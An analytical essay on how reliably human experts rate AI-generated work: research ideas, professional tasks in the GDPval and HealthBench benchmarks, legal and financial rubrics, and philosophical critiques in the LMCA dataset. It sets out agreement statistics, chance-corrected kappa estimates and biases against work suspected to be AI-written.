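A research proposal is harder to judge than a paper because it has no results. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 natural language processing researchers each propose a new way of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors. A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics.

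The study compared three sets of 49 ideas: ideas from experts, the AI ideas that the AI system ranked highest, and AI ideas that one of the researchers selected. Seventeen ideas were in both AI sets. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and in a small test experts could then identify the AI ideas no better than by guessing. Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four for each idea. The table shows the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

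| | Experts' ideas | AI ideas, AI's selection | AI ideas, researcher's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher than the experts' ideas for novelty, and the set selected by the researcher also scored significantly higher for excitement. The other differences could be due to chance. The experts may not have submitted their best ideas, as 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot. On average, the experts ranked their submitted idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

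Overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Reviewers apparently gave little weight to whether anyone could carry out the idea.

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly divided each idea's reviewers into two groups. They used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other group agreed. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for a set of ICLR 2024 papers. If the second group's scores were split at the median and scores were roughly normal, 56.1% would imply a correlation of only about 0.12 between the two groups.

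Like the ratings of forecasters' rationales, these ratings are much more reliable for comparing two sources of ideas than for picking the best idea from one source.

Reviewers who see only a few of a source's ideas also can't tell how repetitive the full set is. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* addresses this by comparing the whole distribution of AI ideas with the ideas in published papers.

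### What carrying out the ideas revealed

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the experts' ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose their preferred topics but received an idea at random. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

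| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the experts' ideas' scores on all four measures. The experts' ideas then scored higher on every measure, but these final differences were too small to rule out chance when the analysis used one average score per idea.

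Part of the drop was probably due to chance. AI ideas had led by 0.4 to 0.5 points on expected effectiveness in the full set, but by 1.2 among the ideas that were carried out. Because the original ratings were so unreliable, some of that extra lead would have disappeared if new reviewers had rated the same proposals. This effect can't explain the result for novelty, where the AI ideas' original lead was about the same in both sets and still vanished.

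The original ratings also barely predicted which individual ideas would do well. Their correlation with the later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for experts' ideas. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be moderately positive. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and from about −0.32 to 0.57 for experts' ideas.

In their comments before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that a method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be worthy of any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". In almost all the reviews written afterwards, reviewers considered how well the method had performed. For example, one AI idea for making a chatbot more empathetic turned out to be hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, which reviewers could not have learned from reading the proposal, however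 carefully.

Other weaknesses were already in the proposals. Reviewers of the finished papers complained about missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and unsuitable measures of success, which the original reviewers had rarely mentioned. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another planned to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, which a reviewer had praised as a potentially major contribution. To save time and money, the researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation.

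Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and none of the experts' ideas did. Leaving out those six did not shrink the gap, so impractical plans explain little of it. But the original reviewers could have found some of the flaws by looking up the dataset or estimating the cost of the study. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, compared with 53 for reviewers of the finished projects.

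## Experts grading professional work done by AI

Si and colleagues' first reviewers rated ideas that nobody had yet tried. Experts can also judge finished AI work, such as a legal brief or a budget, by the standards of their own occupation. In 2025, OpenAI published two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems) that collect such judgements. In GDPval, a professional compares whole pieces of work and picks the better one, while in HealthBench, a physician decides whether an answer meets one criterion at a time.

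### Comparing whole pieces of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. These occupations have the highest total wages in those sectors among jobs done mostly on a computer. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their real work and supplied a finished piece of work for each. The main results use 220 of the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average.

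The graders in OpenAI's *GDPval* came from the same occupation as the task. They saw the request, any files that came with it and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained why. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By the time OpenAI presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, the top model's figure had risen to roughly 74%.

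Some of the tasks require little judgement. In one, a golf club's concierge turns written steps and screenshots into a guide for colleagues. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists all the occupations. Those closest to strategic or evaluative work include lawyers, investment analysts, operations managers and compliance officers. Even their tasks mostly don't require deciding what the problem is, because the prompt supplies the context. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length.

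To measure agreement, they scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the AI system's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is:

A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one grader scored a win and the other a tie, that counted as half agreement. Agreement averaged 70.8%, about the same as for the online workers who chose between short rationales, and lower than the 81% for experts trained in logic.

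Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct this figure for chance, arguing that kappa and alpha are less suitable for ordered scores, although weighted kappa and alpha can both handle such scores. The correction matters because chance agreement can be high. GPT-4o beat the professional only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who voted at random in that proportion would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, they would agree 52% of the time. If chance agreement across all the models was between 50% and 60%, then the observed agreement of 70.8% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.27 to 0.42. Chance agreement also helps to explain why graders agreed most about the weakest models.

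The win rates are much more dependable than single verdicts. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 verdicts per model. The standard error of a win rate is therefore about one to three percentage points, depending on how strongly verdicts on the same task are correlated.

The researchers also asked other experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost a comparison. In 23% of these ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better. Experts chose this option by disagreeing with the original grader, so they probably knew the first verdict and may have been reluctant to contradict it. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts rated the work bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", so work that lost a comparison was often still usable.

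Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. If chance agreement was 50–60%, the grader's agreement above chance was only about half to three quarters of the experts'. The grader agreed with experts less often about work by strong OpenAI models, and the researchers note that language models often favour their own output.

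A newer ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, uses the same tasks and rates AI systems on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into scores much as the Bradley–Terry model does. In late 2026, the top three systems were within 10 points of each other, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. The scale's reference point is another AI model, so the ratings don't measure how the systems compare with professionals.

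### Scoring one criterion at a time

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives an example in which an answer earns five points if it "Explains indication for insulin therapy". Other criteria deduct points for faults. A language model usually does the scoring, but OpenAI also had physicians score some answers to check the model's scoring.

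*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. In nearly every case, two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. The physicians found the criterion met in 77% of judgements, so two physicians judging at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is therefore about 0.36, no better than the estimates for whole-text comparison in GDPval.

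However, the check used only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians might agree more about specific ones, such as the criterion on insulin.

Disagreement was highest on criteria about whether an answer asks for missing context (30.0%), followed by whether it refers emergencies properly (25.8%), and lowest on how it handles uncertainty (19.2%). The low figure for handling uncertainty is encouraging, but these percentages aren't corrected for chance. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones.

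Only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being more lenient than others. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise. This overstates the noise because their model has no term for the answer itself, so the remainder includes cases where physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't. With a kappa of 0.36, real differences make up about 36% of the variation. Subtracting the 15.8 points for criteria leaves roughly 20 points that are probably real differences between answers.

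In the same study, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed in only 13.4% when medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Answers to open questions are therefore not necessarily harder to rate. But a medical grading criterion may only require an answer to say that the evidence is unsettled, which is much easier to check than whether it argues well for one side.

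An advantage of written criteria is that others can check them. *Position* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, with medical guidelines, mostly using a language model. It found support for 881 and classed 150 as not clinical. Guidelines contradicted 28, so physicians who applied those criteria consistently could still reward bad advice.

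HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, and its score adjusts for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians outscored physicians who answered the same questions with unlimited time and web access. Part of that lead may come from covering more of the points on the grading list, which doesn't always make the advice better.

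### Rubrics for law and finance

Experts can agree more when they use criteria written to produce agreement. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 legal and financial tasks, with 19,356 criteria for scoring the answers. Each criterion had to test one thing, contain all the information needed to score it, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on. Two experts then scored answers to 101 of the tasks.

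| | What experts decided | Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which whole piece of work was better | About 0.27–0.42 (estimated) |
| HealthBench | Whether an answer met a general criterion | About 0.36 (estimated) |
| PRBench | Whether an answer met a criterion written for the task | 0.59 |

The PRBench figure is clearly the highest, partly because the rules excluded criteria that experts would dispute. The best AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

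Such rubrics can also assess reasoning. PRBench has a category for handling uncertainty, and in *ProfBench* (2025), which covers consulting, finance, physics and chemistry, 62.9% of the criteria concern reasoning. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) scores legal reasoning issue by issue and reports excellent agreement among human experts. Strong language models agreed with those experts at an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74, and the experts were stricter than the models about whether two legal concepts were equivalent.

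*FrontierFinance* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 between graders who used a rubric to score AI systems' financial models. This is extremely high, although a wide spread in the quality of the work may partly explain it. When the graders and the lead expert disagreed, it was mostly about whether a financial model was built to be easy to verify, maintain and rely on, which is a judgement about the whole model. They rarely disagreed about whether the numbers were correct.

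Experts can also disagree about which criteria belong in the rubric. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three finance analysts compared an expert's rubric with a computer-generated one for each of 45 questions, without being told which was which. They usually preferred the generated rubric, but their chance-corrected agreement was low. On the 18 questions where the generated rubric was longer, two analysts sometimes preferred the expert's and the third never did. Experts can therefore agree closely when applying a finished rubric and still disagree about what a good answer should contain.

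### A strategy memo under six criteria

Suppose an AI system writes a memo advising a furniture retailer to open ten shops in Poland. Two experts in retail strategy score it on six criteria:

| Criterion | What the memo does | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one option on the first page | Recommends opening ten shops | Met | Met |
| Estimates the cost of each option | €40 million for shops, €12 million for online sales | Met | Met |
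| Considers an alternative | Discusses selling only online | Met | Met |
| Gives a range for first-year sales | €25–35 million | Met | Met |
| Names something that would change the advice | A 15% rise in rents | Met | Met |
| Answers the strongest objection | Argues that the main rival won't cut prices, because it didn't when a competitor entered the Czech market | Met | Not met |

Both experts have read the memo and the criterion correctly, but they disagree. Expert A thinks the Czech case is good evidence. Expert B thinks the rival has more to lose in Poland, and that the strongest objection is instead that Polish customers increasingly buy furniture online.

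If experts agreed 95% of the time on each of the first five criteria and 65% on the sixth, their average agreement would be 90%. Deleting the sixth would raise the average to 95%. But the sixth is the only criterion that tests whether any of the reasoning is sound, since a memo with poor estimates and a weak alternative can still meet the other five.

The memo could also have a flaw that none of the six criteria covers. For example, its sales estimate might assume large city-centre shops, while its cost estimate assumes small suburban ones. The memo would still score five or six out of six, even though no version of the plan has both those sales and those costs. The rubric's author could add a criterion about consistent assumptions, but only if they foresaw the problem. A general criterion such as "the argument holds together" would cover it, but graders would then have to make the same overall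 judgement that the rubric was meant to replace.

Artificial Analysis, which designs benchmarks, gives legal work no credit if it contains a serious invented claim, even if it meets every grading criterion.

Someone comparing two whole memos has a better chance of noticing that the sales and cost estimates don't fit together, but might also prefer the memo with the better charts. GDPval's graders often considered style and layout as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, mainly the formatting, raised its win rate by five percentage points. A verdict on a whole text can therefore reflect the quality of the argument without showing how much that quality counted.

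Some newer benchmarks combine rubrics with pairwise comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes AA-Briefcase, which tests AI systems on 91 tasks from long business projects. It uses a rubric to grade whether the work succeeds at the task, and compares pairs of responses separately on the quality of the analysis and on presentation. Separating the comparisons should make it harder for attractive slides to hide weak analysis, although a halo effect could still let one rating influence the other. According to eesel AI's *What is AA-Briefcase?*, three AI models judge the work, so the results don't show whether human experts would agree more under this design.

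### Whether graders can tell which work is AI

OpenAI did not tell GDPval's graders which work came from an AI system, but the graders may have guessed. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting all the research ideas in one style. Doing the same to a slide deck would change part of what the graders were supposed to judge.

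People often rate a text lower when they know or suspect that AI wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which people preferred AI-written answers when the source was hidden, but less so once they knew the source. In another study, people rated identical texts much higher when they were labelled "Human" rather than "AI". *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the same effect for paintings, which 565 people rated lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled as AI-made.

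Other evidence is more about the author than the text. In 13 experiments with over 3,000 participants, disclosing AI use reduced trust in the individuals and organisations that disclosed it. In a separate study, disclosure made writers seem less qualified but did not change readers' trust in the quality of the text.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* also reports that the penalty appears when people believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human content. GDPval's graders were in this situation, because they compared human and AI work side by side. Professionals who spend an hour on a comparison may rely less on such cues than ordinary readers do. But if suspicion turned one in ten deserved AI wins into losses, a model that should win half of its comparisons would win only 45%.

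Suspicion could also make the graders look more reliable, because a shared dislike of AI writing would make them agree more often. GDPval's results can't show how large either effect was. Asking graders afterwards which work they thought was by AI would help only a little, because they might guess "AI" whenever the work was poor. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) had readers rate a text's author, told them what percentage of the text was AI-generated, and asked them to rate the author again. People asked twice may change their answers because they think the researchers expect it. A cleaner test would give different experts the same piece of work, labeled at random as produced by a person or an AI system.

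Specific criteria probably leave less room for this bias. If an answer explains why a patient needs insulin, even a physician who dislikes AI writing can hardly deny it. In Koehler's study of scientists, prior beliefs had less effect on specific judgements than on general ones. In the furniture memo, the sixth criterion would be the most open to bias, because an expert who suspects that AI wrote the memo could easily demand a better answer to the objection.

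## Philosophical arguments rated by specialists

The two experts who scored the furniture memo disagreed only about whether it had answered the strongest objection. Cooper and colleagues built a dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), in which specialists judge only objections. Each entry contains a position text, which makes or defends a claim, and a critique that tries to refute it, which the specialists rate on seven dimensions. Because the questions are conceptual and language models wrote many of the critiques, LMCA comes closer than any of the earlier cases to testing whether experts can reliably rate AI reasoning that has no answer key.

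The version in the 2025 paper has 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety and decision theory (the study of rational choice). The researchers took 168 positions from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult cases, the researchers had models write many critiques and AI judges rate them. They then selected some that the best judges disagreed about and some that those judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly.

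Rating a short critique of a short position took 5 to 15 minutes on average. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the researchers' announcement of an early release, reports that some ratings took more than half an hour.

### What the seven scores mean

Raters give each dimension a score from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
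| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader can work out what the critique means, after some effort |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

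This task is narrower than applying the fifteen-part taxonomy or the intelligence rubric, since raters judge how much one text weakens another. The rubric for this task also gives the numbers a fixed meaning. If strength multiplied by centrality is 0.25, a reader who had fully accepted the position should lower their confidence in it by a quarter.

In one of the rubric's examples, a position infers Z from "X or Y", where X and Y are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true. Z then has a 75% chance. Refuting X alone would cut that by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. A critique of both X and Y has a centrality of 1.

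Other rules stop raters from rewarding empty text. A critique should generally get a strength of 0 if it only asserts that the position "does not justify its claims" or reports that most philosophers disagree. A nitpick can be entirely correct and still have no strength or centrality. A critique with one decisive argument and nine bad ones keeps its strength score but gets a lower score for correctness. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

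The overall score starts from strength multiplied by centrality. Raters then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding, so a perfect refutation that is confusingly written might get only 0.5.

### Judging an argument without settling its conclusion

The dataset depends on the thesis that people can judge arguments on conceptual questions more easily than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues add that it helps to judge an argument alongside the claims it responds to, and sometimes to judge one dimension at a time. They also assume that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions.

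The "Aunt Dahlia" example shows the difference between the two kinds of judgement. One critique mistakenly finds an "ought" in the first premise, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Another opens with almost the same words but finds the "ought" in the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. For the derivation to work, the second premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim.

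| | First premise: three experts | First premise: Claude Opus 4 | Second premise: three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought", and the experts clearly thought the second had established this. They still gave the first critique a score near zero because its reason for that conclusion was wrong. They did give it full marks for centrality, because the position would collapse if the argument's first premise really did contain a moral claim.

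Claude Opus 4 correctly described the first premise as only reporting a belief, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning. Showing models example ratings prevented some of these failures.

The experts' near-perfect agreement here shouldn't be taken as typical. A careful reader can work out whether the first premise contains a moral claim, because this is close to a question of logic. Many philosophical disputes also depend on what people find plausible.

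Some position texts rest entirely on a disputed view, such as that God exists, and some critiques simply reject that view. Raters then have to take a side on the conclusion. Even when they don't, rating arguments only partly answers a question. Someone who knew that ten objections to utilitarianism scored between 0.2 and 0.6 would still have to work out how much the objections overlap and whether the rival theories face worse ones.

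### Why strength and centrality go together

It is often unclear exactly which claim a critique attacks, and choosing one claim over another can raise one score and lower another. One position text praises approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about tactics. In the critique, a voter named Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think tactically.

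If the critique targets the claim that voters needn't think about tactics, it refutes that claim almost completely, but the position has other points in its favour. The broader claim that approval voting lets people express their preferences is more important, but the critique does less damage if that is its target. One expert rated the critique 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, while another gave it 0.50 and 0.67. Multiplying each expert's two ratings gives 0.32 and 0.34, and both experts gave an overall score of 0.35.

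Cooper and colleagues therefore don't try to resolve disagreements in strength or centrality scores individually, and compare ratings using only the product of the two. They kept the separate scores because these helped raters think about a critique and understand each other's ratings. The experts who used the fifteen-part taxonomy also had trouble separating dimensions, but their scheme had no similar way to combine overlapping ones.

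### Measuring the distance between two ratings

To compare a model's rating with a human's, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted average of the differences between their scores, which they call the custom weighted loss:

Loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (strength × centrality)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

Here |Δ| is the size of the difference between the two scores. If the human gave the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the loss is instead half the difference in overall scores plus half the difference in clarity scores. This version leaves out strength and correctness because someone who can't tell what a critique is saying can't score them meaningfully.

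The loss is 0 when two ratings are identical, and it can't exceed 1. For the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise, the distance between Claude Opus 4 and Emery Cooper, the main rater, was:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.73

The other two experts were only 0.02 and 0.045 from Cooper.

Unlike an intraclass correlation or alpha, this measure doesn't account for how much the critiques differ in quality. If nearly all the critiques were weak and every rater gave them low scores, the distances would be small even if the raters couldn't tell better critiques from worse ones. The distances are therefore most useful for comparing raters on the same critiques.

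### Fifty-two critiques and eight hours of discussion

To test the ratings, four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques, which covered 19 positions. A fifth expert rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. The raters then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. They were told to change a score only because of a point about the critique itself, never just because others disagreed.

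The table shows how far each set of ratings was from the average of the experts' final ratings. The ranges run from the closest expert to the furthest.

| | All 52 critiques | The critiques that all six experts rated |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' initial ratings | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| Experts' final ratings | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

GPT-5 was the best model at the time. Across all 52 critiques, every expert's initial ratings were closer to the final average than GPT-5's were. On the smaller set, the expert furthest from the final average was barely closer to it than GPT-5 was, and with so few critiques the difference could easily be due to chance.

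Emery Cooper also double-checked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's. Her average distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Since all the final distances on the full set were between 0.058 and 0.069, she made roughly 70–85% of her total improvement before the discussion began. She could consult AI judges' ratings while double-checking, but felt that this helped little compared with looking again.

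If this result holds generally, asking experts to check their own scores would be a much quicker way to improve reliability than long meetings. However, Cooper had rated many of these critiques under earlier versions of the rubric, so some of the gain may have come from applying the current version. Her checked scores also influenced her final scores, which were included in the average.

### What the raters disagreed about

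Differences of interpretation were the hardest to resolve. When a vague critique points towards a good objection that the rater already knows, raters disagree about how much credit it deserves. This happened particularly with AI-written critiques, which sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident and then showed a misunderstanding of it. Cooper and colleagues suggest using positions that need longer and more detailed critiques, because a sophisticated argument is harder to read into a bad text than a simple argument is.

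Raters also have to decide how much background knowledge to assume. One position text argues that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, which selecting an embryo doesn't do. Many people find this view intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The critique deserves a higher score if raters judge it on first impression than if they take these objections into account.

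Large differences in correctness scores often arose because raters had estimated the proportion of true claims by eye, and these differences were usually easy to settle. When strength scores fell between about 0.2 and 0.8, raters sometimes differed by up to 0.3 and could not find a concrete reason. Near the ends of the scale, they could usually find one, even for the difference between 0.01 and 0.1.

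After the discussion, the vast majority of large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. This is a lenient standard, because one expert could still give a critique 0.35 and another 0.65. Three disagreements remained larger:

- In one, the raters interpreted the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
- Another concerned a proposal to match every district's ethnic mix to the country's, by relocating households if necessary. The critique said that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because raters disagreed about whether anyone who makes such a proposal must already have taken this point into account.
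- The third concerned freedom and disability.

The position in the third case is that a lack of money or ability doesn't make people less free, because only other people's interference can do that. The critique's counterexample is a hypothetical pair of people, one born without legs and the other deprived of both legs soon after birth by a government that selects people arbitrarily for this treatment. According to the critique, it would be odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree when both live with the same limitation, so freedom must depend on a person's situation, regardless of its cause.

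| | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The raters agreed completely about what the critique was attacking. They disagreed about how compelling the example was, which also affected their correctness ratings, because the critique includes the claim that its verdict is the intuitive one. Cooper's and Oesterheld's ratings were 0.40 apart by the custom loss, more than half the distance between Cooper's and Claude Opus 4's ratings on Aunt Dahlia's first premise.

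A reader who thinks freedom means not being interfered with may see nothing odd in treating the two people differently, since the government wronged only one of them. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the examples people find compelling are closely related to the conclusions they already accept. The thesis that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions is therefore weakest for arguments that appeal to intuition, which are common in philosophy.

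The researchers found that this caused much less disagreement than interpretation did. They also report that raters with opposite views about one critique's conclusion agreed closely about the critique's strength. This supports the thesis, but it is a single case. The raters scored critiques but not conclusions, so the researchers couldn't compare how much raters agreed about each. Recording every rater's opinion of every conclusion would allow that comparison and show how often those opinions predicted the scores.

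### Whether other experts would agree

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and nobody else rated more than 211. Relying on one main rater keeps the standard uniform, but it also means that models are scored against her personal judgements. On the freedom critique, a model that agreed with the other three experts would lose marks. Later work such as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) has the same limitation, because it compares models with a single reference rater on human-written LMCA critiques.

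Cooper and colleagues respond by comparing her first ratings with those of three other experts, each on a different number of critiques:

| Expert | Critiques rated | Expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts were 22–33% closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. These results are in some ways better evidence than the validation test, because they cover more critiques and don't compare anyone with an average that includes their own score.

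In the validation test, each expert's final score counted towards the final average, but GPT-5's did not. With four raters, a score that is 0.08 from the average of the other three is 0.06 from the average of all four. Comparing each expert only with the others would increase the final distances by about a quarter, to roughly 0.07–0.09. The initial distances would rise by at most about 0.02, so even the furthest expert would still be closer than GPT-5 on the full set.

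A more serious concern is that the raters belong to one research community. Four of the six wrote the paper, and the other two are colleagues thanked in it for discussions. People who have read the same literature may share opinions about which arguments are good, which wouldn't show up as disagreement. The meetings could have made this worse. At NeurIPS, discussion within committees hardly increased agreement between committees. The instruction to change scores only for good reasons may have helped, but only a second panel could show whether it did. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

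*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), a study from outside this group, found much less agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts, then revised the definitions in response. The two authors and three philosophy graduate students judged whether each of 60 counterexamples was valid. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, with an average of 0.27. Correlations between their scores for each counterexample's importance ranged from 0.23 to 0.52.

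Raters again disagreed partly because they interpreted the text differently. Under one definition, to accuse someone is to say that they did something wrong. The proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted it. A fourth thought the mother was making an accusation and the definition covered it. The fifth pointed out that the definition was ambiguous, because "say that they did something wrong" could mean describing an act that happens to be wrong or saying that the act was wrong.

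Drucker and Mahowald's raters had no rubric as detailed as LMCA's and didn't discuss their verdicts. Counterexamples depend heavily on intuitions about how to use a word. All 60 also came from the same model, so they may have varied less in quality than the LMCA critiques. The low agreement suggests that philosophical training alone isn't enough to produce agreement like LMCA's, but given these differences, it doesn't show that outside philosophers would disagree with the LMCA ratings.

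The raters did agree that many of the counterexamples were bad. On average they accepted 32%, while Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, accepted 60% of the same set. In 96 of the 108 cases where a human and the model disagreed, the model accepted the counterexample and the human rejected it.

Experts' standards may also change over time. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As the scholars became more familiar with generative AI and increasingly recognised its formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. LMCA's rubric should be less vulnerable to this, because raters judge how much a critique damages a position, not whether it is real philosophy.

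### Whether style gives the author away

Except in some early ratings, raters didn't see who had written a critique, but Cooper and colleagues say it was often obvious who had. AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the researchers themselves were almost always strong. If the raters had expected this and let it influence their scores, they would have agreed more often for a reason unrelated to the arguments. A model could also do well on the dataset just by recognising the style.

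*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides indirect evidence from an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B, which rated 100 critiques that the experts had scored 0.1 or less. The model gave the AI-written critiques an average score of 0.72 and the human-written ones 0.62. It may have overrated fluent writing, or the experts may have been too harsh on critiques that sounded like AI. The selection of critiques also contributed to these results, because the researchers had deliberately included some that AI judges overrated.

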